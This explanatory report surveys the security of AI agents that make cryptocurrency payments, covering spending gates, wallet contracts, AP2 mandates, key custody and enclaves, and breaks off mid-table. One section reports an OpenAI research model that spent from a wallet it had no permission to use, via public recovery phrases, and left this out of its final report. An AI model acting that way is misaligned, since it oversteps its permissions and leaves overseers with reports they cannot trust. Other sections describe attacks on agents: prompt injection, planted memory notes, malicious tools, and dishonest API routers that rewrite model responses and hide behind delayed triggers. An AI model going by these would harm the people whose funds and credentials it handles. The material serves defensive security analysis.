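Anthropic's published results improved quickly during 2026. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* covers Claude Opus 4.8, whose system card (the developer's report on a model's tests) dates from May. Opus 5 followed two months later, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on it succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.0% for Opus 5, and 2.6% and 2.8% for two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

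General ability does not seem to determine resistance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, yet it did slightly better on the Gray Swan test.

With zero successes in 129 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 3/129, or about 2.3%, at 95% confidence (by the statistical rule of three). That bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If the firm's agent met one skilled attacker every day, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded within 30 days would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Most agents probably meet skilled attackers much less often than that, but nobody seems to have measured how often.

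Companies' injection results are hard to compare. VentureBeat's survey of safety documents found that Anthropic tested four kinds of use and repeated its attacks, while OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave one score for one kind of use. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

In June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison discussed a case in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed (Willison, 2026). He agreed that training had made the attacks much harder, but still advised against deploying any system where an injection could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might get through. A payment on a blockchain is a clear example of such damage. His advice would rule out most agents that hold money, unless something other than the model limits the possible loss to an acceptable amount.

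### Memory, tools and packages

An agent usually starts each session with an empty conversation, but many runtimes save notes and load them later. An attacker who uses a malicious web page to plant a false note keeps some influence over the agent after the page is gone. For example, the note might say that a seller has moved to a new payment address. The agent could load it weeks later and treat it as its own record. Restarting the agent or blocking the page would not remove the note.

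*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), a Princeton study of agents that run on ElizaOS, treats planted memories as a form of "context manipulation", meaning tampering with the material a model works from. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) points out that a database row, a shared file or a queue of scheduled jobs can also carry an attack from one session to another. These places often keep no record of where a value came from, so a later session cannot tell a fact that staff entered from one that came from a stranger's page.

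The policy gate would catch the false payment address because it isn't on the firm's list, but it would miss a note that always recommends a listed seller's most expensive file.

Tools create a different problem because the model reads a tool's description and the host runs its code. A malicious description gives the attacker input control. Malicious code can give the attacker host control immediately, without any mistake by the model, unless the runtime isolates the code. The same applies to skills, which are bundles of instructions and sometimes code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In *MalTool* (2026), generating a working malicious tool cost between 1.3 and 3.3 cents on average, depending on the model.

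Ordinary software packages carry the same risk. LiteLLM is a widely used program that gives agents a single connection to many models. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that two malicious versions appeared on the main public repository for Python packages in March 2026 and collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets from the machines that installed them. If the research firm had installed one on a machine that held its private key, that single update could have taken the firm from no compromise to key control.

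Other software on the same machine can sometimes trigger an agent without writing anything for the model to read. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. A click could start any of nine built-in tasks, but the agent did not check that the click was real, so another browser extension could fake one. The attacker could only choose among those nine tasks, not make arbitrary requests, but could still expose the user's email. If the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, it would read the email silently.

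### Services between the agent and the model

Many agents reach their model through an API router, a service that offers many companies' models under one account. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router receives the agent's request, chooses an account with a model provider, forwards the request and relays the answer. Routers can lower costs, switch to another model when one fails, and give access in places where a provider restricts it.

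The router can read and change everything the agent and the provider send each other. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which uses a separate encrypted connection to reach the provider.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested whether routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes the method in more detail. The researchers opened an account with each router, connected a coding agent in a sandbox, and gave it realistic tasks. They ran every command that came back and monitored the sandbox for suspicious activity. As bait, they also sent through the routers login credentials for Amazon's cloud service (AWS), whose later use they could detect, and the private key of an Ethereum account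 holding a little money.

| What the router did | Paid routers (of 28) | Free routers (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into the model's responses | 1 | 8 |
| Used the planted AWS credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Took ETH from the planted account | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers inserted malicious code. The sample of paid routers, with one case in 28, is too small to show whether they are worse than free ones or equally bad. The figures are also weak evidence about large commercial services, because the study left out enterprise services and most of its routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities.

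The true rate among these routers may be higher than 2%, since some of them hid what they did. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Another attacked only when the agent was running commands without human approval, and only on projects in two programming languages. A firm that tested either router with ten requests would probably have seen nothing wrong. The researchers acknowledge that other routers may have had triggers they never set off.

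Honest operators can also expose their customers, because one router may buy its access from another. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and strangers began sending other people's traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens of text and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent was running commands without asking for approval. The users had chosen only the first router in the chain and could not see the rest.

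A well-behaved model does not help against a dishonest router. Training a model to resist injection improves the response it produces, but a router can change that response before the runtime receives it and acts on it. With a direct connection, the response produced and the response received are identical, so people tend to treat them as the same thing. With a dishonest router, the model might correctly request a payment of 20 USDC to the seller of shipping prices, while the runtime receives a request to pay 100 USDC to someone else. The model may not find out afterwards, because the router also handles the next message to the model and can change the record of what happened.

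Fu and colleagues measured the effect on four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They used 400 malicious samples and altered responses in ways that ranged from crude replacement to changes with a matching explanation. Without extra protection, none of the agents stopped any of the attacks. A list of permitted actions and a review by another language model both helped in some settings, but neither fully solved the problem. The study did not test payment agents, but one that used a router would face the same gap between r and r′. A person who approves payments based on the agent's explanation would also be exposed, since the router can rewrite the explanation.

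How much control a dishonest router has depends on how the principal built the agent. If the agent can only request payments from a separate signer, the router has request control. If the agent can also run commands on its own computer, the router can change those commands and gain host control. If the private key ever appears in a message to the model, the router can copy it.

The best solution would be for model providers to sign their responses, so that the runtime could check that r′ equals r. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues found no major provider that did this. Signatures would not stop a router from reading secrets, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* instead proposes running routers inside hardware that can prove which software it is running. As a stopgap, Liu and colleagues tested a gate that permits only commands involving approved websites and packages. It blocked every attack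 in their main benchmark and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands, but an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time.

A gate for payments should work better than a gate for commands. The gate can check the recipient and amount of a simple USDC payment exactly, whereas a command can have almost any effect, and an attacker can hide a harmful one behind an approved name. This advantage disappears if the router can reach the signer through some other command, so mandatory mediation is especially important here.

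A firm can also run its own router, but then it has to keep that software secure. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM that let any logged-in user make the router send the owner's provider credentials to an outside address. LiteLLM's developers fixed the flaw in August 2026.

### Money that thieves have actually taken

Confirmed thefts from working agents, with stated amounts, are much harder to find than successful experiments. The router that took ETH using the key Liu and colleagues planted as bait got less than $50, and no agent was using the account. The address on the fake documentation page Zscaler described had received payments, but all of them were larger than the price on the page, so they may have come from earlier scams. Fu and colleagues mention that the malicious LiteLLM versions collected wallets, but give no figure for any losses.

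This could mean that such thefts are rare or that they go unrecognised, and the evidence does not show which. If Hodge is right that agents moved only $5,000 to $11,000 a month over x402 in 2026, there was little to steal through that protocol. However, a payment that an attacker caused looks the same on the ledger as any other, and a victim who discovers one has little reason to publish it. The bridge thefts show that criminals will try to steal keys that control enough money, so a low count today is weak evidence about what will happen if agents hold much more.

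### A case with no attacker

On June 26, 2026, an OpenAI research model that nobody had attacked spent tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the incident from OpenAI's own report. The model's task was to update a trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum where transactions still carry a fee but the tokens have little real value. According to *OpenAI Research Model Used Public Seed Phrase To Spend From Unauthorized Wallet* (Faridi, 2026), the model belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family, and its instructions allowed it to deploy new contracts but supplied no funded account.

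The model first tried to get free test tokens from services for developers, and failed. It then wrote a script to check 362 addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases. A recovery phrase is a list of words that software can use to compute an account's private key, so anyone who knows the phrase can spend from the account. One account held enough tokens, which the model used to pay the fees. Internal logs show that it considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It did not mention the spending in its final report. OpenAI discovered the incident 91 days later, on September 25, in an audit of past runs.

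According to Grigera Naón, OpenAI saw this reasoning as the main risk, because the model relied on its own estimate of the harm when it should have had the owner's consent. The damage was trivial this time, but a model that reasons the same way could misjudge the harm to an account that matters to someone.

The assumption that an agent may propose any transaction does cover this model's effect on its principal's own wallet. The guarantee that A(R) ≤ 500 holds for every sequence of requests, whether a thief or an overeager model produced it. The protection is slightly weaker in practice, because the firm's list of recipients works partly by removing a thief's motive. The list does not deter an agent that would overspend with a listed seller to finish its task.

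The assumption does not cover harm to third parties, because the firm's guarantee concerns only the firm's own losses. Mandatory mediation doesn't protect them either, because it applies only to requests to the firm's signer. An agent that finds someone else's key can sign with its own software and spend that person's money without contacting the policy gate, even if the gate works perfectly.

A strict gate might make this more likely. The OpenAI model turned to other people's accounts after the permitted ways of getting tokens had failed, and an agent is in a similar position when the gate refuses its payment. One incident is weak evidence for such an effect, but the use of available credentials does not appear to be limited to one run. Grigera Naón reports that OpenAI's public list of misaligned behaviour had reached 19 incidents, and that in July OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging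 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using exposed login credentials among other methods.

Misleading reports are a separate gap. The limit on the firm's total loss depends on someone noticing a problem in time. If the firm relies on the agent's own summaries, an omission like the one in June prevents that, even without an intruder. Checking the firm's balance on the ledger would reveal unauthorised spending from its own account, but not from anybody else's. A complete log of the agent's actions would reveal both, if the agent cannot edit it and someone reads it.

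After the incident, OpenAI blocked internet access in similar tests and extended its monitoring to all model activity. The research firm could copy the monitoring but not the block, because a purchasing agent cannot work without the internet. The closest equivalent would be to let the runtime connect only to approved services and to make the signer's connection the only route to a blockchain. The firm would also have to add other people's money to its threat model as an asset to protect, along with the agent's ability to sign with any key it finds.

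## Spending rules enforced outside the agent

An agent can obey an attacker completely and still lose little money, if something other than the agent decides which payments the signer will sign. That is the job of the policy gate. The argument for it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker may get the agent to request any payment at all.
2. Every request must pass the gate before the signer signs it.
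3. The gate judges the exact message awaiting signature, not the agent's description of it.
4. The agent cannot change the policy or the counters that record its spending.
5. The loss therefore cannot exceed what the policy permits.

Assuming that an attacker controls every request is deliberately pessimistic. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for Google's AP2 is similarly pessimistic. It assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. Each of the remaining premises has failed in real software or in a research prototype.

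### The eight checks in AESP

The gate in Wang's AESP takes the agent's policies one at a time and applies eight checks in a fixed order. The table lists these checks with the research firm's rules.

| Check | The firm's rule | If the policy has no such rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amount per transaction | At most 100 USDC | The request fails |
| 2. Time of day | 09:00 to 21:00 | Any time |
| 3. Recipient | Ten listed addresses | Any recipient |
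| 4. Blockchain | Three listed chains | Any chain |
| 5. Type of transaction | Four listed types | Any type |
| 6. First payment | A person reviews it | No review |
| 7. Minimum balance | 10 USDC must remain | The agent may empty the account |
| 8. Budget | 500 in any 24 hours, 2,000 in any seven days, 5,000 in a calendar month | The request fails if the policy has no limits for that token |

A request that passes all eight checks goes to the signer. A request that fails any check goes to a person, who may approve it anyway, so the limits are binding only for payments that no person reviews.

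An empty list of recipients in the last column permits everyone, so a manager who deleted all ten sellers to stop the agent would instead let it pay any address. AESP requires a fingerprint or face scan before anyone clears the list. It requires only an ordinary confirmation to add an address, even though a thief would need to add only one.

The first-payment review also applies only once per policy, not once per recipient. After someone approves a payment to one seller, the agent can make its first payment to each of the other nine without a review.

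Limits apply separately to each token on each chain, and AESP does not add them together. If the firm held 5,000 USDC on each of three chains, with the same limits on each, a hijacked agent could spend a total of 1,500 USDC a day.

The budget check comes last, and it both reads and updates the counters. Suppose the agent has already spent 400 USDC today and sends two requests for 100 at the same moment. A gate that checked both before recording either would approve both, bringing the day's total to 600. AESP prevents this by checking the budget and reserving the money in one uninterrupted step. The gate counts the reserved money as spent when it releases the signature. It doesn't reverse this if the payment never appears on the blockchain, because the agent could still submit the payment later. This prevents overspending, but it also lets an attacker block the firm's purchases for a day,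 without moving any money, by requesting five signatures and discarding them.

An agent might also try to exceed its budget by creating helper agents. In AESP, the principal must sign a certificate for each helper, and the gate deducts the helper's spending from the parent's budget too.

### One broad policy defeats many narrow ones

An agent in AESP can have several policies, and a request needs to satisfy only one of them. Suppose the firm writes ten policies, one for each seller, with a limit of 100 USDC per payment. A manager then adds an emergency policy that allows 2,500 per payment to any recipient, with budgets of 5,000, no minimum balance and no first-payment review. A thief's request to send 2,500 to an unknown address fails the first ten policies but passes the eleventh, and two such payments empty the account.

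A workable solution would be to keep the current rule and add a ceiling that applies to every request. The certificate that identifies an AESP agent already contains a maximum transaction amount, but none of the eight checks uses it. Requiring a request to satisfy every policy would not work, because a payment to one seller would fail the policies for the other nine. Wang leaves it to the principal to avoid broad policies, and requires human authorisation for changes that widen an agent's permissions.

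This problem affects budgets less than recipients. Wang describes a gate that keeps one running total for each agent and token, so ten policies with daily limits of 500 USDC together allow 500 USDC a day rather than 5,000. A policy with a higher limit still raises the amount allowed for any payment that satisfies it.

### Whether every request passes the gate

Mandatory mediation, which Wang calls DA1, is the most important premise. Wang states that the guarantee is void if a compromised agent can call the signing functions directly. The protocol cannot ensure that DA1 holds, because that depends on how someone installs the software.

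In a browser, Wang's reference design puts the gate, the budget tracker and the signer together in a Web Worker, a separate thread whose memory the agent's code cannot read. The agent can only send it messages. On a server, the design uses either a worker thread or a separate process. These are probably not equivalent, though Wang treats them as if they were, because threads share one operating-system process. An intruder who can run arbitrary code in that process may be able to reach the signer's memory. A separate process under its own user account would give much better protection.

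Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, make the same assumption about a different kind of gate. Their agent must express each action as a logical formula, which a solver checks against fixed rules. The adversary is the language model itself, which may be superhuman and able to read every rule but cannot bypass the gate or change the rules. The gate stopped every attack in two test scenarios, including attempts to split a forbidden transfer into small, innocent-looking steps. The core check took 0.44 milliseconds on average. These results are encouraging evidence for the rules and the solver, but because the threat model assumes that the gate can't be bypassed, they can't show that this is true of a real installation.

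Mediation can fail when a program has two routes to the same action and checks only one. NVD's *CVE-2025-46834 Detail* describes such a flaw in Modular Account, a smart-contract wallet from the blockchain company Alchemy. The owner could give an agent a session key and limit it to a list of contracts. The code that enforced the list did not check one of the wallet's routes for carrying out requests, so the holder of any session key could bypass the list. Tenable's *CVE-2025-46834* adds that the holder could transfer all the tokens out of the account.

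### Whether the gate reads the real payment

A compromised agent can mislabel a request, for example by describing a message as "20 USDC for shipping prices" when the message grants someone an unlimited allowance. AESP's gate ignores the label and parses the message itself to check the recipient, amount, token, transaction type and any allowance. It will not sign a bare hash, which is a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the message's content. If it cannot parse a message, it sends the message to a person.

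However, two of the eight checks need the current time and the account's balance, which are not in the message. In Wang's planned tests, each request arrives with both. A working gate would have to use its own clock and get the balance from a source the agent cannot influence. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could pass these checks by reporting a false time or balance.

The gate also has to interpret every kind of message it signs, including messages that move no money. Ethereum's EIP-7702 feature lets an ordinary account run a smart contract's code. *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (2025) explains that once a victim signs one malicious authorisation, every later call to the account runs the attacker's code. A gate that checked only amounts would approve that authorisation.

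*Proof-Gated Signing* acknowledges a similar gap in its guard, which checks only transactions and so misses permits. A permit is a signed message that grants an allowance without a transaction from the owner. The gap matters for the research firm because an x402 payment in USDC is also a signed message that somebody else submits. A guard that checked only the agent's transactions could miss the agent's most routine payments.

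Even a correct reading of the message can be wrong about its effect. The first draft of *Proof-Gated Signing* counted the amount written in a payment as the amount the payee would receive. An independent audit pointed out that some tokens deduct a fee from each transfer, so part of a payment could go to the token's owner without counting as a loss. The firm can avoid this by allowing only USDC.

### Whether the agent can change the rules

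If an intruder could reset the spending counters, the budgets would no longer limit total spending. The intruder could take 4,990 USDC in one morning through fifty payments of up to 100 USDC, because each would be treated as the first of the day.

Wang therefore extends DA1 to cover stored data. The gate must keep the policies, counters, reservations, first-payment records and freeze status where the agent runtime cannot write. On a server, a file owned by a separate user account is enough. In a browser, the data must be in a separate extension or belong to a different web origin. Ordinary browser storage under the agent's origin does not qualify, because the agent's code can rewrite it. The gate accepts a policy only if its hash matches one in a certificate signed by the principal. Review decisions, policy changes and freezes also need the principal's signature.

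This protects against a hijacked agent but not against mistakes by the people who run the gate. For example, restoring the gate's files from last week's backup could erase a week of recorded spending and give the agent a fresh budget.

### How much the rules still allow

Suppose all the premises hold, someone has already approved the first payment, and an attacker controls the agent indefinitely, while nobody freezes the agent or adds money. The attacker reaches the weekly cap on day 4 and can start spending again on day 8, when the first day's spending drops out of the seven-day window.

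| Day | Taken each day (USDC) | Total by the end (USDC) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 5 to 7 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 8 to 11 | 500 | 4,000 |
| 12 to 14 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 15 | 500 | 4,500 |
| 16 | 490 | 4,990 |

After n days the loss is L(n) = min(4,990, 2,000 × ⌊n/7⌋ + 500 × min(n mod 7, 4)), where ⌊n/7⌋ is the number of complete weeks and n mod 7 is the number of days left over.

So the budgets mostly slow the theft, which takes 16 days instead of seconds. Similarly, in the tests of *Proof-Gated Signing*, an attacker who kept every trade within the policy took up to $4,760 of a $5,000 budget.

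The monthly cap would matter only if the firm topped up the account automatically. Spending would then reach 5,000 on day 16 and stop until the next calendar month. An attacker who began mid-month would get another 5,000 soon afterwards.

### Where the money can go

The firm's list of ten permitted addresses should hinder most thieves more than its budgets do, because a USDC payment goes only to the address in the signed message, and most thieves control none of the ten. But a fixed list of permitted contracts, functions and recipients stopped only 71.4% of the harmful scenarios in *Proof-Gated Signing*.

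A dishonest seller on the list can profit anyway, and so can someone who has stolen a seller's private key. If one of the addresses belongs to a marketplace that collects money for many sellers, the gate cannot determine which seller will get paid. An intruder in the runtime may also want what the agent buys. If the agent buys 500 USDC of data or computing credits each day, the intruder can copy the data or use up the credits.

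The firm can reduce these risks by listing sellers that do not share their addresses with others, and by setting a low per-payment limit for sellers whose goods are easy to resell.

### Bursts and freezes

None of the eight checks limits how fast the agent spends within a day, so an attacker can use up the daily budget as soon as the time window opens. The rolling limit does prevent a worse burst, because if the budget reset at midnight, the attacker could take 500 USDC just before 21:00 and another 500 the next morning.

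An hourly limit of 100 USDC, which AESP does not have, would spread the same theft over the period from 09:00 to 13:00. Someone who saw the first payment and reacted within an hour would lose 100 USDC instead of 500. The limit would also prevent the agent from making several large purchases in quick succession.

The principal can respond by sending a signed freeze command. The gate then rejects requests awaiting review and blocks new ones, and the freeze stays in force after a restart. A freeze cannot recall payments the signer has already released, so an intruder who obtained five signed x402 payments at 09:00 could still submit them after a freeze at 09:05. The gate could reduce this risk by refusing to sign any payment that stays valid for more than a few minutes.

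Revoking an allowance takes a new signature from the account, and a frozen gate will not provide one. The firm therefore needs another way to sign, such as with the principal's own device, which holds the master recovery phrase in Wang's design. Practising this before an emergency would be sensible.

### What AESP's evaluation could show

Wang has specified an evaluation of AESP but has not yet reported results. The evaluation uses 1,500 synthetic requests, of which 1,000 are attacks and 500 are legitimate. The targets are to block at least 90% of the attacks automatically, to block or send for review no more than 5% of the legitimate requests, and to keep the median added delay under 200 milliseconds.

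About 950 of the attacks break at least one rule, so a gate without bugs should stop them. The other 50 or so comply with every rule individually, such as a rapid series of payments that exhausts the daily budget, and the gate would approve them. A score of 95% would show that the software follows its own rules, but it would be very little evidence of what share of real thefts would break one. It is also unclear what would count as blocking, since the published algorithm can only approve a request or send it to a person.

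### Rules in the wallet contract

The firm could instead put its rules in a smart-contract wallet. The agent gets a session key, and the wallet calls an add-on contract, or module, to check each action against that key's permissions. The limits and counters are stored on the blockchain, where only the contract's code can change them, so they still apply if an intruder takes over the entire host, including any gate that runs there. For this reason, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing spending caps, approved recipients and time windows as close to the wallet as possible.

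The firm then has to trust the contract's code and whoever holds the owner's key, which can change the modules. Trail of Bits' *Six mistakes in ERC-4337 smart accounts* (2026), based on audits of dozens of these wallets, describes six common kinds of flaw and warns that a single bug can be as catastrophic as a leaked private key. The rules are also public, so an attacker can read the limits and the list of recipients before choosing a target.

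Wallets have repeatedly had bugs in how they track spending against a limit. Zellic's *Session key maxAmount parameter is not stateful* reports that a Biconomy wallet compared each transfer with the session key's maximum but never added the transfers up. A key with a limit of 100 tokens could send 100 again and again until it expired. Quantstamp, another auditing company, found that session keys in Alchemy's wallet could bypass their token limits because of a mistaken assumption about when certain checks would run.

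Zellic gave an overall rating of medium. It rated the possible damage as critical but the likelihood as low, because owners were supposed to give session keys only to trusted parties. That reasoning doesn't apply to AI agents, since the threat model assumes that an attacker controls the party with the key. A principal reading a wallet audit should probably treat any flaw that someone with a session key can exploit as more serious than its rating suggests.

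### Rules in signed mandates

AP2 puts the rules in a mandate, a signed document that other companies check before they accept a payment. When the user is present, the user approves the final purchase. When the agent shops alone, the user approves an open mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price range, a list of payees and a total budget. The agent later signs a closed mandate for a specific purchase. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant must check the purchase against the conditions, and the credential provider, which releases the means of payment, must check the payment. The user gives approval on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model.

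An intruder on the agent's computer cannot alter a signed mandate, but may be able to use it more than once. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for an early version of AP2. A verifier that checked only the signature and expiry date stopped none of the reused or redirected mandates, while one that accepted each mandate once, and only for the intended task, agent and merchant, stopped them all.

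Version 0.2 of AP2, released in April 2026, added defences against replay but did not fully settle who has to prevent overspending. In the documentation, the shopping agent is told not to approve overlapping purchases under one open mandate, while payment companies "may" reject them. This makes the agent responsible for preventing overspending, even though AP2 considers it a potential attacker. The documentation also suggests that deterministic code could check each mandate before it is signed with the agent's key, which would be a policy gate on the host. The budget condition also requires someone to keep a running total. If two companies kept separate totals for the same mandate, the agent could spend its budget twice.

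A bigger difficulty is that the shopping agent drafts the mandate that is supposed to constrain it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to version 0.2 and rates eight of them as high risk. In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for at most $50. A malicious merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent copies this into an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who gets paid. A second agent should object but doesn't, because someone has loosened its instructions. The user sees the higher ceiling described as headroom and approves it, and the merchant charges $80 with every signature valid. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an earlier study of prompt injection against AP2, also points out that correct signatures do not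 make the information behind a mandate trustworthy.

In another demonstration, a fraudster with a stolen card uses an agent that supplies a low risk score and falsely states that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. AP2's reference implementation does not verify where this information came from, so the payment companies skip the check. A policy gate is supposed to avoid relying on the agent's description in this way. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public deployment existed, so their results show that these attacks are possible, but not how often they would work in practice.

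A misread unit could also cause a large loss. AP2's documentation defines the limits of a price range in cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company wrote a limit of $100.50 as 10,050 cents and another read that number as dollars, the agent could spend a hundred times the intended amount.

### Choosing where to enforce the rules

| Where the rules run | Who checks them | What the principal has to trust | Example of a failure |
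|---|---|---|---|
| Host software, as in AESP | A gate beside the signer | Isolation on the host, protected storage and the gate's code | The agent reaches the signer directly |
| Smart-contract wallet | A contract on the blockchain | The wallet's code, its modules and the holder of the owner's key | A session key ignores its list or limit |
| Signed mandates, as in AP2 | Merchants and payment companies | An accurate approval screen, and companies that check conditions and keep totals | A valid mandate permits $80 when the user wanted to spend $50 |

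Mandates on their own would give the research firm the least protection. The USDC contract checks signatures and balances but doesn't check for AP2 mandates, so an agent that can reach the signer can pay someone without one. Mandates limit the loss only if a credential provider controls the money and refuses to release it without a mandate.

A host gate and a wallet contract work well together. The firm could put the daily limit of 500 USDC and the list of ten recipients in the wallet, and leave the more detailed rules and the human reviews to the gate. An intruder who defeated the gate could then take at most 500 USDC a day instead of all 5,000 at once, as long as the wallet's code was sound and the intruder could not reach the owner's key.

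## Key custody, secure hardware and human approval

Spending rules protect the research firm only if an attacker cannot bypass them to get a signature. That depends on who holds the private key, the computer that runs the policy gate, and what people do when the gate sends them a payment to approve.

### Theft of the key and misuse of the signer

A thief who has copied the firm's private key can move funds without the agent or the signer, including any funds the firm deposits later. An intruder who can't copy the key may still be able to send requests to the signer. The firm can stop this by cutting off the intruder's access, but anything the signer has already signed can still be used. Until then, the policy gate limits the loss to 500 USDC a day. If the signer approved every request, the intruder could take all 5,000 USDC even without copying the key.

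The simplest arrangement keeps the key in the agent's process, where malicious code can read it and the model might reveal it. *Agentic AI Is Loose. Your Security Model Is Not Ready* (Guillemet, 2026) reproduces a developer's post about owockibot, an agent that lost control of a wallet's private key after five days, although the developer had instructed it never to share the key. The agent's main funds were safe because spending them required the developer's signature.

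Holding the key in a separate process keeps it out of the agent's memory. In Wang's design, the principal gives the recovery phrase to an isolated module once, at startup, and the module never returns it. This does not stop an intruder with administrator rights, who can usually read the memory of every process on the machine. Such an intruder might get more than the agent's 5,000 USDC, because the phrase appears to be the master phrase, which software can use to compute the keys to the principal's other accounts.

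Threshold signing gives each of several parties a share of the key, so a thief cannot steal the whole key from one place. A set number of parties can jointly produce a signature without ever assembling the key. Alqithami notes that the danger of a single stolen key has pushed custody toward threshold signing. Suppose signing takes two of three shares, and an attacker has a probability p of stealing each one. If the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least two is 3p² − 2p³, which is about 0.7% when p is 5%. If one administrator account controls all three machines that hold the shares, the chance is closer to 5%.

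Splitting the key among several parties does not by itself prevent misuse. If the other parties co-sign whatever the agent's machine sends them, an intruder on that machine can get payments signed without obtaining a second share. At least one other party has to check each payment against its own copy of the rules before signing.

A hardware wallet is a device that keeps the key in a protected chip and signs a payment only when a person confirms it on the device. Malware on the firm's computers can't copy the key, but it can send the device a fraudulent payment, which will be signed if someone approves it.

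| Where the key is | What has to be true | Who can break it | What the firm then loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | Nobody else can read the process's memory or files | Any intruder on the host | 5,000 USDC at once |
| An isolated process behind the gate | The operating system keeps the processes apart | An intruder with administrator rights, or whoever runs the server | 5,000 at once, and perhaps other accounts |
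| Two of three shares | No attacker controls two parties, and they check payments separately | Someone who controls or deceives two of them | 5,000 at once |
| A hardware wallet | The screen is accurate and the person reads it | Someone who gets a misleading payment approved | Whatever the person approves |

### What an enclave can prove

Process isolation offers little protection from whoever runs the machine, which for a rented server is a cloud company. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is meant to provide that protection. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how one of the main kinds works. A cloud company runs its customers' virtual machines under a hypervisor, a program that can normally read all their memory. SEV-SNP encrypts that memory with a key the hypervisor never has, and the hardware detects tampering.

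The firm also needs to know which program is running on the distant machine. It can find out through remote attestation:

1. As the virtual machine starts, a security processor on the chip hashes each page of memory it loads. The running hash is Dᵢ = H(Dᵢ₋₁, H(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, settingsᵢ), so changing one byte or the order of the pages changes the final value, called the measurement.
2. The program inside the enclave creates a new key pair and requests a report. It adds 64 bytes of its own, such as a hash of its public key and a random number that the firm has just sent.
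3. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the chip.
4. The firm checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to AMD's root key.
5. The firm compares the measurement with the value it expects. It also rejects old firmware or a debugging mode, and checks that the 64 bytes match.
6. The firm sends its secret, such as a private key, over a connection that only the program in the enclave can decrypt.

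To know what value to expect in step 5, the firm or someone it trusts has to compile the software and get exactly the same bytes. Even a different timestamp in the compiled program would change the measurement.

A valid report proves that genuine hardware, with a particular firmware version, started a particular program. Asad and colleagues state that it doesn't prove the program is correct or that nobody has taken it over since. The measurement also doesn't cover anything the program loads after startup, which could include the firm's spending limits if they are in a separate file.

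Attestation also can't show that the program's inputs are trustworthy. If the firm put its policy gate and signer in an enclave, an intruder in the agent runtime could still request five payments of 100 USDC to a listed seller, and the gate would approve them because they satisfy its policy.

An enclave doesn't stop someone from restoring old spending counters either, because after a restart it reloads its saved data from a disk the host controls. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* warns, the host can supply an older version that is still validly encrypted. A gate that accepted yesterday's counters would permit another 500 USDC after every restart, so a malicious host could take 4,990 in ten rounds. A daily limit in the wallet contract would prevent this.

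### A model router inside an enclave

Enclaves seem better suited to programs that only have to pass data on unchanged. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* applies them to API routers. Its design, AEGIS, puts the code that carries requests and responses in an enclave and leaves accounts and billing outside. Software on the agent's side checks the enclave's measurement before sending any text.

Four kinds of attack that worked on an ordinary router failed against AEGIS, which added about six milliseconds to each request. The operator can still block a request and see its length, timing and token count. The trusted part is only 851 lines long, which matters because a measurement is useful only if somebody has read the code it measures. In a small trial, two AI coding agents looked for ten violations that the researchers had planted in the code, and one found eight while the other found all ten.

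The AEGIS design assumes that the model and its provider are honest. If a web page tricks the model into requesting a bad payment, AEGIS will deliver that request unchanged. The design also excludes physical attacks on the enclave. An operator who broke the enclave would have the same control over the agent's requests as any dishonest router. With a working gate, the research firm could still lose 500 USDC a day, and the attack could also expose any secrets in the messages.

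### Physical attacks on enclaves

In 2025, researchers showed that physical attacks on enclaves are much cheaper than many people had assumed. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. According to their paper, *TEE.fail*, earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. Each of the three attacks below uses an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker fits between the processor and the memory.

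| Attack | Systems affected | What the interposer does | Cost |
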